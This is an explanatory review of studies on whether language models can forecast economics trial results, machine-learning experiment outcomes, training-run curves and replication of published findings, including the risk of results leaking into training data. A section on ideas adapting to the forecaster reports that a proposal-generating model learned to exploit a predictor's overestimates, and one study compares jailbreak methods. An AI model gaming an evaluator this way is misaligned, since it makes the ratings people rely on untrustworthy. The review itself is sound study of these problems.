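The sample includes only questions for which the researchers reported a result. Researchers may be more likely to leave out outcomes that showed no effect. If so, the reported effects are larger on average than the effects on all planned outcomes, and a forecast of zero looks worse than it would if every outcome counted. The missing outcomes could be especially hard for models, since the models in EconCausal rarely recognized null results. The sample also leaves out trials with sparse registrations, and Vivalt acknowledges that well-documented studies may be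 the easiest to forecast, so an official with a one-paragraph proposal can't assume the same accuracy.

The newest set has hundreds of questions, but they don't make up for having only 21 papers, because outcomes in one trial share the same treatment and participants. A model that misjudges the program will tend to be wrong about many of them at once. Astra's error was about 40% below that of meta-analyses of older development programs, scaled to match the newer effects, but with so few papers, a gap that large could still be due to chance (p = 0.12). If the gap is real, it is substantial. A statistical model would have to explain at least 40% of the true variation that remained between studies of the same kind of program to close it, and the single most useful study characteristic in the older collection typically explained about 10%.

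With trial noise removed, Astra's root mean squared error is about 0.12 SD, which is small enough to distinguish a program that will add 0.5 SD from one that will do nothing. On the charity's scale, however, that error is $2.40, more than the whole effect of letter B. Errors may well be smaller for treatments with small effects, and half of Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 SD of the result even with the noise included. But an error of that size could still change the choice between two modest programs.

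The largest gap is that nobody put the same questions to people. Vivalt argues that forecasts may improve on the "less well-informed and biased individual beliefs" that guide decisions when there is no trial, but the study doesn't test this. The claim is plausible, since *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* found that scientists systematically overestimate how well behavioral interventions work. But instead of relying on one optimistic official, a government could average the forecasts of a panel and halve the result to correct for optimism. DellaVigna and Vivalt found average human forecasts quite predictive even without that correction, and in the anger experiment 119 researchers did as well as GPT-4. *EconCausal* does compare newer models with people on the same questions, but only with three economists who answered ten questions per task. Astra may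 well beat a corrected panel, and it is certainly cheaper to consult, but its skill of 0.47 was measured against a baseline that always predicts zero.

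## Predicting machine-learning experiments

Machine-learning experiments are a good test of forecasting because researchers can run as many new ones as their budget allows, and no model can have been trained on results that don't exist yet. To test a change to a machine-learning program, researchers train the program on one set of examples and score it on another. This often takes only minutes, and the result is a number that a computer can check.

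Good forecasts would also be useful straight away, because AI agents can propose experiments much faster than anyone can run them, and the larger experiments are expensive. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider training a model by trial and error to propose better ways of building language models, which they estimate could take 25,600 proposals. Testing each proposal on a mid-sized language model would take about 45 hours on a high-end chip, and testing them all would cost more than $16 million.

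### Which of two ideas works better

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict which of two methods would do better on a set of benchmarks, or standard tests. The models were given descriptions of both methods, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into answering harmful requests. The better method was the one that won on more of the benchmarks. The researchers took the methods and results from conference papers, and compared methods only within the same paper because different papers often use different data or settings.

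The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of research ideas, telling it only which idea in each pair won. They also gave it summaries of related papers published before the model's training cut-off in June 2024. The test set had 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after that date. The fine-tuned system picked the winner 77% of the time, while GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored 51.9%. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, did about the same as GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning or slightly better.

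Wen and colleagues' scoring rule makes 51.9% hard to interpret, though they describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing. Models often favor whichever idea comes first, so the researchers asked each question twice, swapping the order of the ideas, and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right. Under this rule, tossing a coin for each answer gets 25% of pairs right, and always picking the first idea gets none.

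GPT-4.1's score of 51.9% means that between 51.9% and 76% of its individual answers were correct. The share is 51.9% if it was wrong in both orders on all the other pairs, and 76% if it was right in only one order on each of them. Some of the gain from fine-tuning may therefore come from making the model's answers more consistent.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a larger collection of 11,488 pairs from 724 leaderboards. A leaderboard ranks methods on one benchmark, so each label depends on that benchmark instead of a majority of several. The researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by roughly one, two or three standard deviations of the scores on that leaderboard, which leaves out close contests. But a leaderboard's entries come from different papers, so a method may win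 because its inventors started from a better language model.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on most of the pairs and tested it on 869 others. They also tested it on 705 pairs from other areas of machine learning, such as speech synthesis, and on a slightly larger version of Wen and colleagues' test set. All the scores below use the rule that both answers must be right.

| Model | Leaderboard pairs | Pairs from other areas | Wen and colleagues' pairs |
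|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 20.1% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to name the winner | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to reason first | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5, most reasoning | 61.1% | 46.0% | – |

The untrained Qwen model scored 2.7% because the order of the ideas determined nearly all its answers, not because it was worse than random guessing at comparing them.

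On the leaderboard pairs, the small trained model beat GPT-5 by 16 percentage points. But its training and test pairs came from the same leaderboards and years, so its training data showed which kinds of method tended to do well on each leaderboard. In other areas its lead disappeared and GPT-5's score also fell, perhaps because some of those pairs had similar results.

The third row of the table shows a model that Mule and colleagues trained to give reasons before its answer. It did slightly better than the other trained version on unfamiliar pairs, but its reasons were often superficial. For example, it would prefer one idea for being more recent, even though neither description included a date. Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning, but its score stayed near 48%.

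### How the pair forecasts compare with experts

Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers to make predictions for 45 of their pairs, all about language processing, with five researchers for each of five topics. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each prediction. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%). Using only the best researcher on each topic gives 27 correct pairs, but Wen and colleagues could identify those five only after seeing the results.

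With 45 pairs, the system's lead over the majority vote is only about one and a half standard errors, if the two made their mistakes independently. The experts had one advantage, since they had to answer each question only once. The comparison is fairly good evidence that the system is at least as good as a group of experts working quickly from summaries, but weak evidence that it is much better.

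The researchers also tested the system on 33 unpublished ideas, each paired with the standard method it was meant to improve on. Other researchers had spent more than 100 hours carrying out each idea. The system was right on 21 pairs (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Always predicting that the standard method will win would be a tougher comparison, since many new ideas fail.

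A model could also do well on published pairs by always choosing the newer method, because papers usually report that their own method wins. The system's accuracy was similar whether the newer or the older idea had won, so it wasn't relying on this shortcut. The researchers then had a language model suggest other shortcuts, such as preferring ideas with more complicated mathematics, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right about 81% of the time when the shortcut pointed to the winner and 69% when it pointed to the loser. These shortcuts seem to influence the system but can't explain most of its accuracy.

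### How much a change helps

A researcher who knows which of two ideas is better still doesn't know whether either is worth the computing time, so Bansal and colleagues asked models to predict the new score itself. The tasks came from eight past contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and included predicting taxi fares, recognizing dog breeds and flagging toxic comments.

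For each task, the researchers started from a program that would have ranked near the middle of the contest. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed and coded four changes to it, then two further changes to each of the four resulting programs. This produced 12 changes per model and task, or 288 in all, and 269 gave usable results. The researchers asked for half the changes to be plausible but make the score worse, so that the results would vary in both directions.

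Five models then received the task, the current program and its score, the idea, and the exact changes to the code. The table compares their predicted changes in score with the actual changes.

| Model | Correct signs | R² | Slope of predictions on results | Slope of results on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
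| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, is the published R² divided by the slope in the column before it.

Bansal and colleagues conclude from the published slopes that every model underestimates how much ideas change the score. But they regressed predictions on results, and a slope in that direction should be compared with the model's R² instead of 1. Each of the five slopes is higher than that model's R², so all five models' predictions were too spread out.

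The predicted changes also varied too much, given how weakly they correlated with the actual changes. Opus 5.5's predictions varied 87% as much as the actual changes, but with a correlation of 0.70 (the square root of 0.49), they should have varied only 70% as much. Kimi K3's varied 58% as much, but given their much weaker correlation, they should have varied only 36% as much.

Someone deciding whether to run an experiment knows the prediction but not the result, so the last column is the useful one. If Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of one standard deviation, the best guess is an actual improvement of roughly 0.8 standard deviations. For the same prediction from Kimi K3, it is roughly 0.6. Opus 5.5 predicted an average improvement of only about 1.2 standard deviations for ideas that improved the score by two, but nobody can tell in advance which ideas those are. The researchers ran each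 idea only once, and the resulting noise lowers R² but does not pull the slope of results on predictions below 1.

The share of correct signs needs a baseline too. The paper's figures imply that about 57% of the ideas failed to improve the score, so always predicting "worse" would be right about that often. Predicting that every idea did what its proposer intended would be right about 74% of the time. The forecasting models weren't given the proposer's intention, but they could often have inferred it. Opus 5.5 beat this second rule by eight percentage points, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 fell slightly short of it.

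Accuracy varied greatly from task to task. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for toxic comments but 0.39 for dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. Each task had at most 36 ideas, so a single result can greatly affect R². In a contest to predict which online requests for a free pizza would succeed, one idea was to add a column showing whether the giver's username was known. This improved the score by 2.75 standard deviations, presumably because the name is usually known only if someone sent a pizza. Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 2.96, and Kimi K3 predicted a decline of 0.54. That idea accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in the task's results.

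More reasoning helped the three strongest models. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. It hardly changed for the other two models. The three strongest models were less accurate when they saw only the description of the idea, without the code. Adding a description of the data and its first 20 rows helped only Opus 5.5. Most of the differences from added context were small enough to be due to chance.

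Two other possible problems turned out to be minor. A forecast makes little sense if the result depends on who writes the code, but when Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each carried out the same 66 ideas, their results differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation on 58 of them. The models' forecasts also weren't noticeably more optimistic for their own ideas than for others'.

In everyday use, nobody would deliberately propose changes that make the score worse, so the results would probably vary less and the good ideas would be harder to tell from the bad ones. An R² of 0.49 may therefore overstate how well Opus 5.5 could sort a list of serious proposals, although noise from single runs lowers the measured R².

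### Learning from past experiments

Bansal and colleagues gave the models no earlier results from the task except the current score. A researcher learns from each experiment before choosing the next, and models can do this well. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

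Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, measured how much past results improve forecasts. They collected 2,653 records of experiments that took a total of 171,862 hours on H100 chips. The experiments cover nine settings, each with its own starting model, training recipe, budget and test. The settings include training small language models from scratch, teaching an existing model mathematics and making a model run faster. Claude Opus 5 predicted how much a proposed change would improve on the starting point, using either the change's description alone or the description and records of other experiments in the same setting.

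The researchers gave the same records to two simple statistical methods. Nearest neighbors predicts an experiment's result from the results of the most similar past experiments, and ridge regression fits a weighted sum of the experiments' features. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual improvements for changes that weren't in the records.

| Setting | Records | Opus 5 without records | Nearest neighbors | Ridge regression | Opus 5 with records |
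|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model (OLMo3) | 320 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Training a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Teaching mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Teaching programming | 34 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Making a model run faster | 457 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

On average, the records raised Opus 5's rank correlation from 0.506 to 0.774. Ridge regression on the same data averaged about 0.60, so a simple method could achieve roughly a third of the improvement. The rest seems to come from combining the records with what the model had already learned about training. Some settings had hundreds of records, but 34 were enough to help with programming.

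Records from other settings helped less. For each of five settings that involved training a small language model from scratch, the researchers gave Opus 5 a set of 244 records from the other four. The records improved its ranking of the ideas more than its predictions of how much each would help. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73, but the average error fell by only about 7%, and the error rose in one setting.

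The simple methods did badly on this task, with average rank correlations of 0.36 for nearest neighbors and 0.25 for ridge regression, and one failure shows why. Nearest neighbors predicted that a variant of Muon, a method for adjusting a model during training, would help in a setting called Nanochat, because most of the records about Muon showed an improvement. But Nanochat's starting recipe already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse by 0.036 on the study's error measure. Opus 5, without any records, predicted that the model would be worse by 0.035.

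Wang and colleagues also compared 13 language models in the OLMo3 setting. The models' rank correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the worst model with records did better than the best model without them. Raising Opus 5's reasoning from the lowest to the highest setting improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting improved it to 0.89. A laboratory with a large archive of its own experiments may therefore gain more from using the archive than from paying for a better model.

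A better overall ranking doesn't always lead to better choices. When the researchers used the forecasts to pick three of 16 ideas for making a model run faster, nearest neighbors had a much lower rank correlation than Opus 5 with records but missed less of the possible gain. In the other four settings, Opus 5 with records made the best choices.

Developers can train a model on past records instead of including them in the prompt. *MLE-World* (2026) tested such a model on Kaggle-style tasks. The model predicted the outcome of running a program more accurately than two much larger models without this training. It also beat three methods that copied an outcome from the training data, such as the outcome of the most similar program, so it had learned to do more than look up past results. Each prediction took at most one-thirteenth of the computing time that the larger models needed.

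### When ideas adapt to the forecaster

Past records become less reliable if someone uses the forecasts to decide what kinds of ideas to generate. Lin and colleagues trained a model to propose improvements to language models by rewarding proposals that a second model, GPT-6 Sol, predicted would work. GPT-6 Sol based its predictions on the records of 100 real experiments.

These predictions put 72% of pairs of new proposals in the right order early in training, but only 37% by the end, which is worse than guessing. Training rewarded proposals that were predicted to do well, and as it continued, more of the high predictions were overestimates. For example, GPT-6 Sol strongly overrated one change to Nanochat that made it much worse. By halfway through training, that change made up 79% of the proposals for Nanochat, up from 30%.

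The remedy was to run some of the highest-rated proposals from time to time and add their actual results to the records. With 136 such experiments over the course of training, the predictions still ordered 61% of pairs correctly at the end. After the first round, the overrated change fell to 8% of the proposals for Nanochat. Running randomly chosen proposals instead of the highest-rated ones led to a model whose proposals gave smaller improvements. A forecaster's accuracy on ordinary ideas is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on ideas selected or designed to get a high rating from it.

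### How a run will end

A researcher can also forecast an experiment's result from its early part and decide whether to let it finish. Zhao and colleagues tested such forecasts on 682 public training runs. For each run, the forecaster received the first 20% of the curve, the settings, a description and parts of the code.

The runs fall into four groups. Three of them, pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, have 150 runs each, mostly from large, well-documented projects. The fourth has 232 runs of various kinds that 184 authors shared on the website Hugging Face. In pretraining, a language model learns from scratch, and its loss (a measure of its errors) usually falls smoothly. In fine-tuning, the loss often drops in steps, each time the training data repeats. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The average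 reward can fluctuate widely.

The table compares the best of 11 language models with the best method that only extends the curve. A skill of 0 means the predictions are no better than repeating the last observed value.

| Type of run | Best language model | Skill | Best curve fitter's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Claude Opus 5 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.55 |
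| Reinforcement learning | Claude Opus 5 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Shared by individual users | Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The small lead on pretraining could easily be chance. Smooth curves contain most of the information needed to extend them, so knowing what the experiment is about adds little. The leads on reinforcement learning and on the shared runs are larger than chance would explain. But doing well on one type of run doesn't guarantee doing well on another, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's skill of −0.15 on reinforcement learning shows.

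Giving Opus 5 the description and code raised its skill on reinforcement learning from 0.33 to 0.43, but lowered it by 0.19 on fine-tuning. All predictions were less accurate on the shared runs, mainly because those runs had far fewer recorded points along the curve. When Zhao and colleagues removed points from the detailed curves to match, even a curve fitted with hindsight became almost as inaccurate as on the shared runs.

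Related runs helped much more consistently than descriptions. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of the three most similar runs in a database of 1,726, leaving out any that differed from the run being predicted only in settings such as the learning rate or the training budget. This reduced its error on pretraining and fine-tuning runs by 39%. Three random runs made almost no difference, and neither did the three most similar runs from a database of only 17.

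A language model isn't necessarily the best tool for making predictions from such records. A curve fitter designed to compare several runs had a skill of 0.82 when given the same three curves and the runs' settings, compared with 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Giving the language models a programming environment and web search raised their costs up to 18-fold and never improved their skill by more than 0.11.

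A language model's knowledge should matter most when training changes after the part of the curve that forecasters can see, because the curve can't show the effect of that change. The researchers trained 72 small models and froze one component in half of them after the visible part ended. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read about the change and correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Choosing the run that was ahead when the visible part ended was right 46% of the time.

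But those 36 pairs all test the same change, so a model only had to know that freezing the component does harm. More impressively, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that freezing it would raise the loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116. Claude Opus 5 was right in 73% of 33 pairs that tested a second change, to how quickly training slowed down at the end.

Forecasters were much worse at predicting failures. Zhao and colleagues mixed 100 runs that eventually failed with 200 similar runs that didn't. The best language models had an AUROC of 0.73 when the failure was 2% of the planned training away, and between 0.61 and 0.67 when it was 10% away.

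The researchers also tested monitors that could stop a run at any of several checkpoints, allowing false alarms on one in five healthy runs. Excluding a rule that tracked the same quantity the researchers had used to label many of the failures, the best monitor was a standard statistical method using features of the curve. It caught 41% of the failures, while the language models caught at most 36%. If 50 of a laboratory's 1,000 runs were going to fail, the statistical method would catch about 20 of them and stop about 190 healthy runs.

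## Predicting whether a published finding will replicate

Suppose the charity reports that letter B raised an extra $2 per recipient, and a second charity plans to repeat the trial with 800 new people per group. A forecaster uses the original result to predict whether the finding will replicate, which usually means that the repeat study shows a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

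Many published findings do not replicate. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), researchers retested 274 positive claims from 164 papers, and 55% replicated. The samples were large enough that the typical repeat study had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, so the true effects were probably smaller. The repeat studies found effects of about 0.10 on the correlation scale, compared with 0.25 in the original papers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

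### Betting on replications

Researchers have been forecasting replications for over a decade, often in prediction markets. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the forecasts for 103 findings from four large replication projects. Before the results were public, researchers stated a probability for each finding in a survey and then traded contracts that paid one token if the finding replicated and nothing if it didn't.

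A trader who thinks a finding has a 70% chance of replicating expects to gain 0.15 tokens by buying a contract at 0.55. Each purchase raises the price and each sale lowers it, according to a formula. In its simplest form, this is:

price = 1 / (1 + e^(−k/b))

Here k is the number of contracts bought minus the number sold, and b determines how far each trade moves the price. The price starts at 0.50 and, if b is 10, reaches 0.60 after four purchases. Researchers treat the final price as the probability of replication, although it can differ from the traders' average belief because some traders bet more than others.

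If a price of 0.50 or more counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right for 73% of the findings and the surveys for 66%. Both were too optimistic. The average price was 0.63, but only 49% of the findings replicated. Low prices were therefore more reliable than high ones. Of the 31 findings priced below 0.50, 28 failed to replicate, but so did about a third of those priced at 0.50 or more.

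More recent results are similar. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports a market on 28 classic psychology findings. The market predicted that 70% would replicate, and 57% did. Prices correlated with outcomes at 0.43. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compared markets with structured group discussions on 37 replications, and both had an AUROC of 0.76.

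A simple rule that predicts a finding will replicate only if its original p-value is 0.005 or less does about as well as the markets. The p-value is the probability of measuring an effect at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true effect were zero. Gordon and colleagues found that 74% of findings at or below this threshold replicated, compared with 28% of the others, so the rule would have been right 72–74% of the time.

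### A formula based on the original p-value

Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, convert the p-value into a probability of replication. Assuming that the measured effect is the true one usually makes this probability too high, because many results that are just significant come from smaller effects and good luck. For example, the charity measured $2 with a standard error of $1, which gives a p-value of 0.046. Under this assumption, a repeat of the same size would have a 52% chance of success.

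Vu and Faridani therefore first estimate how large the true effects in a field tend to be, measured in standard errors. They use the published results of the original studies and correct for journals' preference for significant findings. They then weight each possible true effect z by how common it is and how likely it was to produce the observed result:

weight of z = (share of findings with true effect z) × φ(c − z), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

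chance of replication = Σ weight of z × [1 − Φ(1.96 − z)]

Here c is the measured effect in standard errors, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point. The term in square brackets is the chance that a repeat study of the same size succeeds if the true effect is z.

Suppose 80% of fundraising letters are weak and truly add 50 cents, while 20% are strong and add $2.50. A strong letter is much more likely to produce a measured gain of $2, but weak letters are more common, so there is still about a 60% chance that letter B is weak. A repeat of the experiment would succeed 7% of the time for a weak letter and 71% of the time for a strong one, so the overall chance of replication is about 33%. If the charity had measured a gain of $4, letter B would almost certainly be strong, and the chance of replication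 would be about 69%.

For real findings with a p-value of exactly 0.05, the estimated chance that a replication with the same sample size succeeds is 25% in experimental economics, 22% in psychology and 10% in a set of social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. Publication bias based on p-values doesn't affect these figures directly, because journals treat all findings with the same p-value alike, which leaves the mix of strong and weak effects among them unchanged.

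Vu and Faridani tested the formula on 70 findings that also had market forecasts, after adjusting it for the larger samples in the repeat studies. The table shows Brier scores. The last column is the score for giving every finding its field's overall replication rate, calculated from the counts in Gordon and colleagues. (For psychology, those counts cover a slightly larger set of findings.)

| Field | Formula | Market | Field's replication rate |
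|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.188 | 0.226 | 0.238 |
| Psychology | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.234 |
| Social science | 0.217 | 0.190 | 0.236 |
| All, fields weighted equally | 0.216 | 0.220 | 0.236 |

With only 70 findings, the formula's small overall lead over the markets is weak evidence that it predicts better. Still, it matched dozens of experts who could read the papers and the replication plans. Its probabilities were also well calibrated, while the markets' were too high. But neither was very accurate. Compared with always predicting the field's replication rate, which nobody knows in advance, the formula's skill was only about 8% and the markets' about 7%.

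In another test, trading may even have made the forecasts worse. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports on a market whose opening prices were based on p-values. The opening prices correctly predicted the outcome for 76% of 29 findings and the final prices for 69%, a difference of two findings.

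A language model should therefore have to beat the formula, not just a coin toss or a panel of experts. The formula is easy to compute, and its predictions can't rely on memorized replication results because it uses only figures from the original studies. If a model reads the whole paper and predicts no better than the formula, there is no evidence that the rest of the text helped.

### What automated forecasters have achieved

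Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, used simulated participants to flag findings that might not replicate. Other researchers had already repeated the 14 psychology studies with people, and nine had replicated. Four models, GPT-4o and small versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, each answered every study's questions 1,000 times. If the simulated answers showed a significant effect in the same direction as the original, this counted as a prediction that the study would replicate.

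The researchers scored these predictions with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted successes that were real) with recall (the share of real successes that the model predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Among settings that left at least ten usable studies, the best scores were 0.77 for Mistral, 0.67 for GPT-4o and Llama, and 0.55 for Qwen. Predicting that every study would replicate would score 0.78 on the full set of 14. The reported figures imply that Mistral predicted 8 of its 11 usable studies correctly and GPT-4o predicted 6 of 10 correctly. Always predicting replication would have been correct for seven studies in each of these two sets.

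When the models predicted that a finding would replicate, they were usually right, but they missed many findings that did replicate. Some of these misses occurred because a model gave nearly identical answers every time, so the researchers couldn't calculate an effect and counted this as a prediction of failure. In other cases, the lack of variation inflated the simulated effects to as much as 21.6 standard deviations, while no effect in the human studies exceeded 2.

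In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) had people and computer programs trade in the same prediction markets. The team trained the programs, which were not language models, on 402 earlier replications, using 41 features of each claim, such as its statistics, authors, journal and funding. Each program represented one earlier study and bet that a new study would have the same outcome if the two were similar enough. The human traders were researchers in the relevant fields, who could read the full papers and had $25 to invest in each.

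The markets covered 30 claims, five from each of six fields. The researchers also ran markets with only human participants for the 15 claims from economics, sociology and psychology. The table shows how accurate the final prices were for those 15 claims. The Brier scores are calculated from the published prices.

| Market | Correct predictions | Mean absolute error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
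| People alone | 9 of 15 | 0.443 | 0.244 |
| People and programs | 7 of 15 | 0.453 | 0.258 |
| Programs alone | 8 of 15 | 0.484 | 0.262 |
| Always 50% | – | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that mixed markets consistently matched or outperformed the others. But on these claims, people did slightly better without the programs, and with only 15 claims, all the differences could be due to chance. The programs added little, because their prices for all 30 claims were between 0.61 and 0.76. They predicted that every claim would replicate, which was correct for 17 claims. Mixed markets predicted 16 correctly.

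*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) tested three automated systems designed to predict experts' judgments, and none could tell replicable claims from non-replicable ones.

In the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), a public contest, teams could use language models or any other automated method to predict whether published claims would replicate. They received the text of each claim and, where available, its effect size and p-value. The Center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* compares all three rounds, using each team's best set of forecasts. The last column shows how much more often claims replicated when they were in the top fifth of the teams' forecasts than when they were in the bottom fifth.

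| Round | Claims | Teams that beat always saying 50% | Difference in replication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | about 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

The first two rounds used the same replication program, and teams received the first round's results before the second. The third round used a different program, on health behavior, where fewer claims replicated. The forecasts still separated strong claims from weak ones, but their probabilities were less well calibrated. This suggests that some of what the teams had learned was specific to the earlier program, though 41 claims are too few to be sure.

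The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* says that models need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a viable way of evaluating research. Neither the formula nor the markets did so on the 70 findings. A perfect score isn't possible. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues, 2019) points out that if every effect were real and each replication had a 90% chance of detecting it, even an ideal forecaster would be wrong one time in ten.

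### Substance or surface signs

A forecaster could do fairly well in such a contest without understanding the claims, by predicting that the findings with small p-values will replicate. This is legitimate, because a small p-value is evidence. But it doesn't help a funder choose between two findings with the same p-value. To help with that choice, the forecaster has to judge whether each claim is plausible and whether the experiment could have shown it.

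People can predict to some extent whether a finding will replicate from a description of it alone. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a doctorate in psychology judged whether 27 findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time when given only a plain description, and 67% when also told how strong the original evidence was.

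Researchers seem to depend on the original statistics too. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* found little evidence that researchers could predict the results of 22 tests of new hypotheses, which had no original p-values to consult. According to Marcoci and colleagues, the markets were right half the time. But those hypotheses applied established theories to new situations, and the results of such tests may be harder to predict than those of a repeated experiment.

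Statistical models show which surface features of a study help predict whether it will replicate. Altmejd and colleagues trained one on 131 replications, and its predictions were correct about 70% of the time. Removing the labels for the field made almost no difference, but the model was less accurate when it had only the original effect size and p-value. The other useful features included whether the finding was an interaction, which a program can use without knowing what the study was about.

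Simulated participants test a finding differently, because they respond to the study's materials and don't need its p-value or sample size. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) found that simulations generally reproduced findings less often when the original p-value was higher. This suggests that the models responded to something in the materials that is associated with stronger evidence. But the simulations were compared with the original results, which the models may have read about, rather than with new human replications. In Saynova and colleagues' study, which did use human replications, the simulations did hardly better than always predicting successful replication.

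Models that read the paper itself can also pick up on its style. Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues found in *The Language of (Non)replicable Social Science* that the wording of 299 studies helped predict whether they replicated, even after accounting for their statistics, design and authors. Style may therefore be a useful clue, but authors could easily change it without making their findings more reliable. In *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023) examined a model that had scored more than 14,000 psychology papers from their text. They found that its scores were correlated with language style and that its training data contained duplicate papers.

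None of these studies shows that a language model can judge the substance of a claim well enough to improve on the formula. A more direct test would use pairs of claims from the same field with similar p-values and sample sizes, where only one claim in each pair replicated. Researchers could rewrite both claims in the same plain style, remove the authors' names and ask the model which one replicated. The formula would do no better than chance on these pairs, so a model that beat chance would have to be using other information about the studies.

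## Telling a forecast from a remembered result

Suppose the charity posts letter B's result on its website and the page ends up in a model's training data. If someone later asks the model to forecast the trial, it may answer $2 exactly. This would look like an excellent forecast, but the charity couldn't use it to judge how well the model can predict next year's letters. Researchers call it leakage when a result, or a strong hint of it, reaches a model by any route before the model makes its forecast.

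### How results reach the model

A model can learn a result from the published paper, a press release, or another paper that cites the original. Vivalt screened economics trials for findings that had come out before the paper. Findings from three experiments had appeared in seminar and conference abstracts, and findings from two more had appeared in slides and a program report. In another case, the results for one treatment had already appeared in a separate paper about the same experiment. Vivalt excluded all of these, along with a paper whose author had described a similar finding, possibly from a different study, in the media.

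A study plan can reveal a trial's results, because researchers can edit a registry entry after they have seen their data. One of the plans in Vivalt's collection, for an AI-tutoring trial, dates from May 2026, two years after the researchers first registered the trial. It included tables of how many students took part and how much they used the software, and Vivalt removed these tables before asking for forecasts. Vivalt found no main results in any of the documents, but couldn't rule out that some researchers had revised their plans after seeing the results. For example, if researchers deleted an outcome that the treatment hadn't changed, the shorter list would be a clue that it had changed the remaining ones.

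Models with web search can look up the result. Researchers who test forecasts on past events often set the search engine to return only pages from before a certain date, but El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, found this unreliable. They ran date-limited searches for about 390 forecasting questions with known answers. For 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page revealed the answer.

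Some websites had updated old pages, and others displayed the wrong date. For a question about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a 2016 article beside a link to news of a December 2023 launch. A page can also reveal the answer by omission. If a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran runs to 2025 and includes no war, the reader can infer that there was none by 2024.

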